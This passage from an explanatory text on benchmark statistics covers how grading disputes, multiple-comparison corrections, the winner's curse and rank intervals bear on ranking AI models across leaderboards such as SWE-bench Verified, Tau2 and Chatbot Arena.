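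Suppose a second grader disagrees with 32 of the 400 marks. In nine cases it rejects an answer of A's that the first grader accepted, and in seven it accepts an answer of B's that the first rejected. If all 16 of these changes were right, A would go from ten questions ahead to six behind. If a person reads those 16 answers and upholds at least seven of the original marks, A stays ahead on these questions. To publish a corrected score, the person must also read the other 16 disputed answers, because correcting only marks that favored A would bias the comparison against it.

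The check finds only errors that someone has disputed, so it misses mistakes shared by both graders. It also doesn't measure random noise, but the interval for A's lead can easily be widened to allow for unresolved marks. On 200 questions, each mark is worth half a point, so four unresolved marks that could go against A move the lower end of the interval from −1.2 to about −3.2 points.

Correcting a single grading error can make a lead of many questions lose statistical significance. If A had won 27 of the 40 discordant questions, it would have led by 14, with a p-value of 0.04. If a corrected answer key then moved one question from A to B, the split would be 26 to 14 and the p-value would rise to 0.08.

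## What ranking can a table of many methods support?

A table with many rows will usually show large gaps, some of them significant, even when all its methods are equally good. Suppose 20 methods answer the same 200 questions once each. Each method has 50% accuracy, and on any given question they are all equally likely to be correct, so their scores differ only by chance. By Wang's rule, the paired variance is p(1−p) = 0.25, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of √(0.25/200), or 3.5 points. Each score therefore varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 3.5/√2, or 2.5 points (five questions).

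The largest and smallest of 20 draws from a normal distribution are 3.73 standard deviations apart on average, so the first and last methods in this table would differ by about 9 points. The leader would be about one point ahead of the runner-up. At the 5% level, an average of 9 or 10 of the 190 pairs of methods would differ significantly, and about 92% of such tables would contain at least one significant difference.

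### Exact ties, rounded ties and statistical ties

About 11 of the 190 pairs would have the same number of right answers. The difference between two counts has a standard deviation of 7.1 questions, so the chance of a tie is 1/(7.1 × √(2π)), or 5.6%. Even for tied pairs, the 95% interval for the true gap extends about seven points in either direction.

Rounding creates more ties. If the table prints whole percentages, 123 and 124 right answers out of 200 both appear as 62%, and the number of tied pairs in the example roughly doubles to 21. Rounding can also enlarge a gap, since 122 and 123 right answers, half a point apart, appear as 61% and 62%. If two methods each solve 123 questions but one paper prints 61.5% and another prints 62%, a table that copies both scores will show one method ahead when they are tied.

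Two methods are statistically tied when the data don't show which is better, even if their printed scores differ. In the example, every pair less than about seven points apart is tied, which is roughly 180 of the 190 pairs.

### Why ties don't chain

In the running example, method A got 124 of the 200 questions right and method B got 114. Suppose method C got 104. A's five-point lead over B and B's five-point lead over C are not significant, but A's ten-point lead over C is, with a p-value of about 0.004. A can beat C even though B ties with both, because a statistical tie only means that the evidence is too weak to separate two methods, and two gaps that are too small to detect can add up to one that is large enough.

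Many tables can't be divided neatly into groups of tied methods. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested 12 models on questions about Indian financial regulation. Five models scored between 81.5% and 89.7%, and four of those five were statistically tied. The remaining seven, at 70% to 79%, didn't separate into second and third tiers. Gemma 3 4B, the best of the seven, was significantly worse than the top five and tied with the other six.

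*PerfArena* (2026) ranks 13 models by the performance of the code they write. It avoids the problem by naming only the "tied leaders", the models that no other model beats significantly. In the running example, A and B are tied leaders and C is not, even though C ties with B.

Error bars on individual scores can't show which pairs are tied either, because the gap needed to separate two methods is smaller when the methods are similar. With two similar methods and one unrelated one, a very wide bar on the unrelated method could still give the right answer for each pair, but with four methods this can fail. Suppose A and A′ are versions of one model, B and B′ are versions of another, and a gap is significant above two points within a family and above seven points between families. For the bars to stop overlapping at exactly the right gap, the half-widths of A and A′ must add up to two, and so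 must those of B and B′, which makes four in total. But the half-widths of A and B must add up to seven, and so must those of A′ and B′, which would make the same four half-widths total fourteen, so no set of bars can be right for every pair. Wang therefore recommends that leaderboards publish comparisons of all pairs.

### Bonferroni and Holm corrections

Comparing every pair of six methods takes 15 tests. If all six are equally good and each test uses a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm, called the *family-wise error rate*, is far above 5%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.05/15, or about 0.0033. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, because the chance of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of the individual tests' chances.

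The price is a larger benchmark. The required $z$ rises from 1.96 to 2.94, so the sample-size formula asks for

$$\frac{(2.94+0.84)^2}{(1.96+0.84)^2} \approx 1.8$$

times as many questions. For a five-point gap near 50% accuracy, that means about 1,430 questions instead of 785. With 20 methods and 190 pairs, the factor is 2.6.

*Holm's procedure* gives the same protection and finds more differences. It sorts the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/K$, the next with $0.05/(K-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. To see why this is safe, suppose $K_0$ of the pairs are really equal. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least $K_0$ p-values remain, so the threshold is at most $0.05/K_0$. The chance that any of the $K_0$ equal pairs has a p-value that small is at most 5%.

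Suppose methods A to F got 124, 114, 104, 100, 92 and 80 questions right, and Wang's rule holds for every pair. Under Bonferroni, six differences pass, with p-values up to 0.0019, but A's lead over C (p = 0.0043) and D's lead over F (p = 0.0045) fail. Holm's procedure tests these two seventh and eighth, against thresholds of 0.05/9 = 0.0056 and 0.05/8 = 0.0063, so both pass. The ninth difference, B's lead over D, has a p-value of 0.047 and fails, so the procedure stops.

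On real tables, the correction can remove more than half of the apparent differences. In the study of financial regulation, 36 of the 66 pairs differed significantly without a correction, and 15 or 16 did with Bonferroni, depending on the random seed of the bootstrap. Only 11 pairs remained significant when the test also allowed for related questions.

The number of comparisons to correct for depends on which claims are made. Kotawala distinguishes claims about neighbours in the ranking, of which there are $K-1$ for $K$ models, from claims about all pairs. Evaluators must choose between the two before they see any p-values. Chandrahas corrects for all 36 pairs among nine models, even when discussing only the eight neighbouring pairs, because a ranking implies an order for every pair.

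A milder alternative, the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, limits the expected share of false positives among the differences it declares significant. This suits a first screening, where a few false positives do little harm. In Kotawala's 40 comparisons, every significant gap above five points remained significant under this procedure. Of the ten gaps between two and five points, the number that lacked enough questions rose from four to six with Bonferroni.

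### One planned comparison or the best of many

A researcher who names a single comparison in advance, such as a new prompt against the current one, needs only an ordinary test at the 5% level, however many other rows the table has.

Now suppose the researcher tries 19 new prompts and reports only the best. If all 19 are exactly as good as the current prompt, any given one has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better, but the best of them has about a 20% chance. Correcting for 19 comparisons solves this, and it leaves real differences easier to detect than correcting for all 190 pairs would. The researcher could also choose the best prompt on one set of questions, then test it once against the current prompt on a fresh set, as a planned comparison.

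Readers can't make the correction if they don't know how many versions a developer tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the voting site Chatbot Arena let a few large companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten variants raised the top score by about 100 points. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes. In tests on the real site, a company could get a higher score even by submitting identical models.

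### The winner's curse

The top score overstates its method's accuracy on average, because the method reached the top partly through good luck (the *winner's curse*). In the table of 20 equal methods, the highest score averages 54.7%, although the winner's true accuracy is 50%. The lowest score is too low by the same amount on average.

How much the winning score is overstated depends on how close the methods are. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that the overstatement is never greater than when all methods are equal. In an example from *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026), two models are tested on 500 tasks. If their true accuracies are 50.0% and 50.5%, the worse model wins 43% of the time, and the winning score is 1.2 points too high on average. If the accuracies are 50% and 60%, the overstatement is less than a hundredth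 of a point.

Adding more entries inflates the top score further. With 100 equal methods instead of 20, the top score would average 56.3%. If those 100 methods joined a leaderboard one at a time, they would set four or five records on average, counting the first entry, even though no method is better than the others.

Xu and colleagues estimate the overstatement by resampling the tasks. For a benchmark with $N$ tasks, their program draws $m$ tasks at random with replacement, where $m$ is $N^{0.9}$ rounded down (268 for a benchmark of 500). It ranks all the models on the drawn tasks and records how far the winner's score on them exceeds its score on the full benchmark. The estimate is this excess, averaged over 5,000 draws and multiplied by $\sqrt{m/N}$.

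An ordinary bootstrap would draw $N$ tasks each time. It treats the observed gaps as real, so two equal models that happened to finish a point apart would stay about a point apart on average across resamples. Drawing fewer tasks makes the noise larger relative to those gaps, so near-equal models swap places more often, as they would on new tasks. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high before correction, 0.46 after an ordinary bootstrap correction, and 0.21 after the correction that draws fewer tasks.

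Xu and colleagues also checked the correction on real data by splitting the tasks of 14 benchmarks into halves, picking the winner on one half and scoring it on the other. The winner scored 2.4 points lower on the second half on average, and the correction reduced this difference to 0.7 points. The correction can be too large when the leader really is far ahead. In the example with a ten-point gap, it subtracted 0.18 points from a score that needed almost no adjustment.

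### Rank intervals from paired tests

A *rank interval* is the range of positions that the data allow for one method. To construct it, an evaluator tests every pair, applies a correction such as Holm's, and counts. With $M$ methods and rank 1 as the best:

$$\text{best possible rank} = 1 + \text{number of significantly better methods}$$

$$\text{worst possible rank} = M - \text{number of significantly worse methods}$$

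The eight differences that Holm accepted among methods A to F give these intervals:

| Method | Right answers | Significantly better methods | Significantly worse methods | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 124 | none | C, D, E, F | 1–2 |
| B | 114 | none | E, F | 1–4 |
| C | 104 | A | F | 2–5 |
| D | 100 | A | F | 2–5 |
| E | 92 | A, B | none | 3–6 |
| F | 80 | A, B, C, D | none | 5–6 |

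If all eight differences are real, every interval contains its method's true rank, so the chance that any interval is wrong is at most 5%. The intervals can also be used to identify the top methods. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) places a model in the top $k$ if its worst possible rank is $k$ or better. Here, with 95% confidence, A is in the top two and B is in the top four.

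An evaluator interested in only one method can correct for just the five comparisons that involve it, which gives a narrower interval. The interval's 95% guarantee holds for a method chosen in advance, but not for whichever method ranks first.

The result also depends on what counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models on 57 subjects from MMLU, with 100 questions per subject and 100 prompt wordings. When they treated every mark as a separate observation, even models with very similar scores were clearly distinguishable, with intervals of a single rank. When they treated the subjects as a sample and used one average per subject, the intervals overlapped, and three models could each have ranked fourth. Only these wider intervals can be used to infer how the models would rank on other subjects.

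### How large is the leading group on real leaderboards?

Xu and colleagues use the same resamples to build rank intervals and tiers. A model's interval covers the middle 80% of the ranks it received across the resamples. The program then goes down the table and adds models to the top tier as long as all their intervals share at least one rank. Without this requirement, a chain of overlapping intervals could put models with no rank in common in the same tier.

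| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Adjusted top score | Entries in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 82.0% | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |

Tau2 tests agents on simulated customer service. The SWE-bench Verified data came from a February 2026 version of the leaderboard, where two agents using Claude 4.5 Opus tied for first place. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-placed entry came first in 26.4%. The tied agents' percentages differ because they solved different tasks.

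The size of a tier depends heavily on the chosen level. With 95% intervals instead of 80%, the top tier on SWE-bench Verified grows from 13 entries to 24. When Xu and colleagues let tasks from the same repository vary together, the tier shrinks to four, though they treat that calculation as a stress test because there are only 12 repositories. On Tau2 Telecom, letting related tasks vary together makes the clear winner less certain, reducing its share of first places from 94% to 76%.

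A shared rank is also a weaker condition than a statistical tie. In the table of six methods, the rule puts A, B, C and D in one tier because their rank intervals all include 2, yet A is significantly better than both C and D. Readers still have to compare two members of a tier directly to know whether they differ.

Resampling can produce unreliable rank intervals if it ignores ties. In simulations in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time when some methods were equally good, compared with 98% for intervals from paired tests with Holm's procedure. Equal methods share a range of ranks, but a bootstrap that starts from their observed scores tends to give them separate ranks. Xu and colleagues try to fix this by drawing fewer tasks, but their proof that this works assumes that methods are either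 exactly equal or clearly separated, and real methods often fall in between.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points, the estimated overstatement of the current leaders' scores. Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a new record only if their lead exceeds this overstatement. Wang's rule requires a larger lead. By that rule, a lead on 500 tasks near 79% accuracy has a standard error of 1.8 points, so it must exceed about 3.6 points to be significant.

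### Ranks across several tasks

Many leaderboards average over several benchmarks or subjects, and a method's average rank may not predict its rank on a new one well. Neuhof and Benjamini's hierarchical procedure uses paired tests to compute an interval for a method's rank on each task, then combines these into an interval for its rank on a new task.

It combines them by sorting the best possible ranks from all $N$ tasks and taking a value near the good end, then sorting the worst possible ranks and taking a value near the bad end. With 47 subjects and an allowance of 50% for variation between subjects, these are the 12th and 36th values. If the new task comes from the same population as the old ones, its interval is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted list, so the chance that it lies outside the two chosen values is at most 50%. The 5% error allowed within each task lowers the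 guarantee to 45%. On ten MMLU subjects held back from the calculation, coverage was at least 45% on average for all 15 models. A stronger guarantee would require wider intervals.

The results show that an average score can hide important details of how methods compare. On abstract algebra, the 15 models' intervals overlapped almost completely, while on high school macroeconomics the models formed several distinct groups. On TabArena, a leaderboard of 44 prediction methods on 51 datasets, one version of a nearest-neighbour method ranked above five others by overall score, but the rank intervals placed every version of that method consistently at the bottom.

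Among 45 models on Chatbot Arena, Neuhof and Benjamini found one clear leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The next seven models had overlapping rank intervals, mostly from 2 to 7 or 8. The leader scored 44 points above the second model, which scored only 19 points above the eighth. A list of ranks would not show the sizes of these gaps, so they recommend publishing the scores alongside the intervals.

### Leaderboards that people watch while results arrive

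Evaluators often look at the standings before all the questions are done, and stop when the order seems clear. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models on 2,000 questions and checked the rank intervals 200 times during each run. The intervals had a nominal error rate of 5%, but at least one false statement appeared in 30% of the simulations with Holm's procedure and McNemar's test, and in 51% with a paired z-test. With a single planned look, the rates were 3.3% and 3.6%.

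Their alternative extends the betting idea that Gao and colleagues used for pairs. It starts with every possible ordering of the models, including orderings with ties. Three models have 13 such orderings, and eight have 545,835. Each pair of models has two imaginary gamblers, one betting on each model. The method permanently discards an ordering once the gamblers who bet against it have, on average, 20 times their starting money. As with a single gambler, the chance of ever discarding the true ordering is at most 5%. Because the method averages the gamblers' money, this guarantee holds even though the models answer the same questions and tend to succeed together. The method reports only the statements that hold in all the remaining orderings. In the simulation, it made a false statement in 1.6% of the runs.

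Khosravi and Huo replayed results from the Open LLM Leaderboard in random order. Halfway through MMLU, their method had certified the order of half of the 190 pairs among the twenty highest-scoring models. Halfway through the smaller ARC-Challenge, the share was close to zero. Narrower questions need far less data. The method needed only 6.2% of the full evaluation to settle which of 395 models belonged in the top three on MMLU, because it could drop weak models early.

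In this replay, the correct order is the order on the complete benchmark, so the certified statements don't cover data noise. The method also requires a fixed list of models, but public leaderboards change mostly because new models join. Adding one model to a table of 20 creates 20 new comparisons that the old correction doesn't account for.

### What use is a wide interval to someone who must choose?

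A rank interval of 1 to 6 is little help to a company that has to choose one method. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the winner's curse in randomised experiments, makes this objection precise. When someone has to pick one option, the loss compared with the best choice depends only on which option they pick, not on how accurately they estimate its value or whether they can prove it is better.

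If the methods cost the same, it makes sense to pick the one with the highest score even when its lead isn't significant. In the example with two models half a point apart, the top scorer is the better model 57% of the time, and choosing it loses only 0.2 points on average. When the true gap is large, the top scorer is almost always the right choice. Waiting for significance would leave the company with its old method, which may be worse than any of the candidates.

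But methods rarely cost the same, and the uncertainty matters when they don't. If B costs half as much as A, the company needs to know how much accuracy it might give up by choosing B. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −1 to 11 points, so the data are consistent with B being anywhere from 1 point more accurate to 11 points less accurate. The rank intervals (1–2 for A and 1–4 for B) don't show the size of this gap.

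The ranking alone is also not enough to predict how well the chosen method will work. The leading agent on Tau2 Airline scored 69%, but a customer-service team that chose it for that score should expect about 66% on similar tasks.
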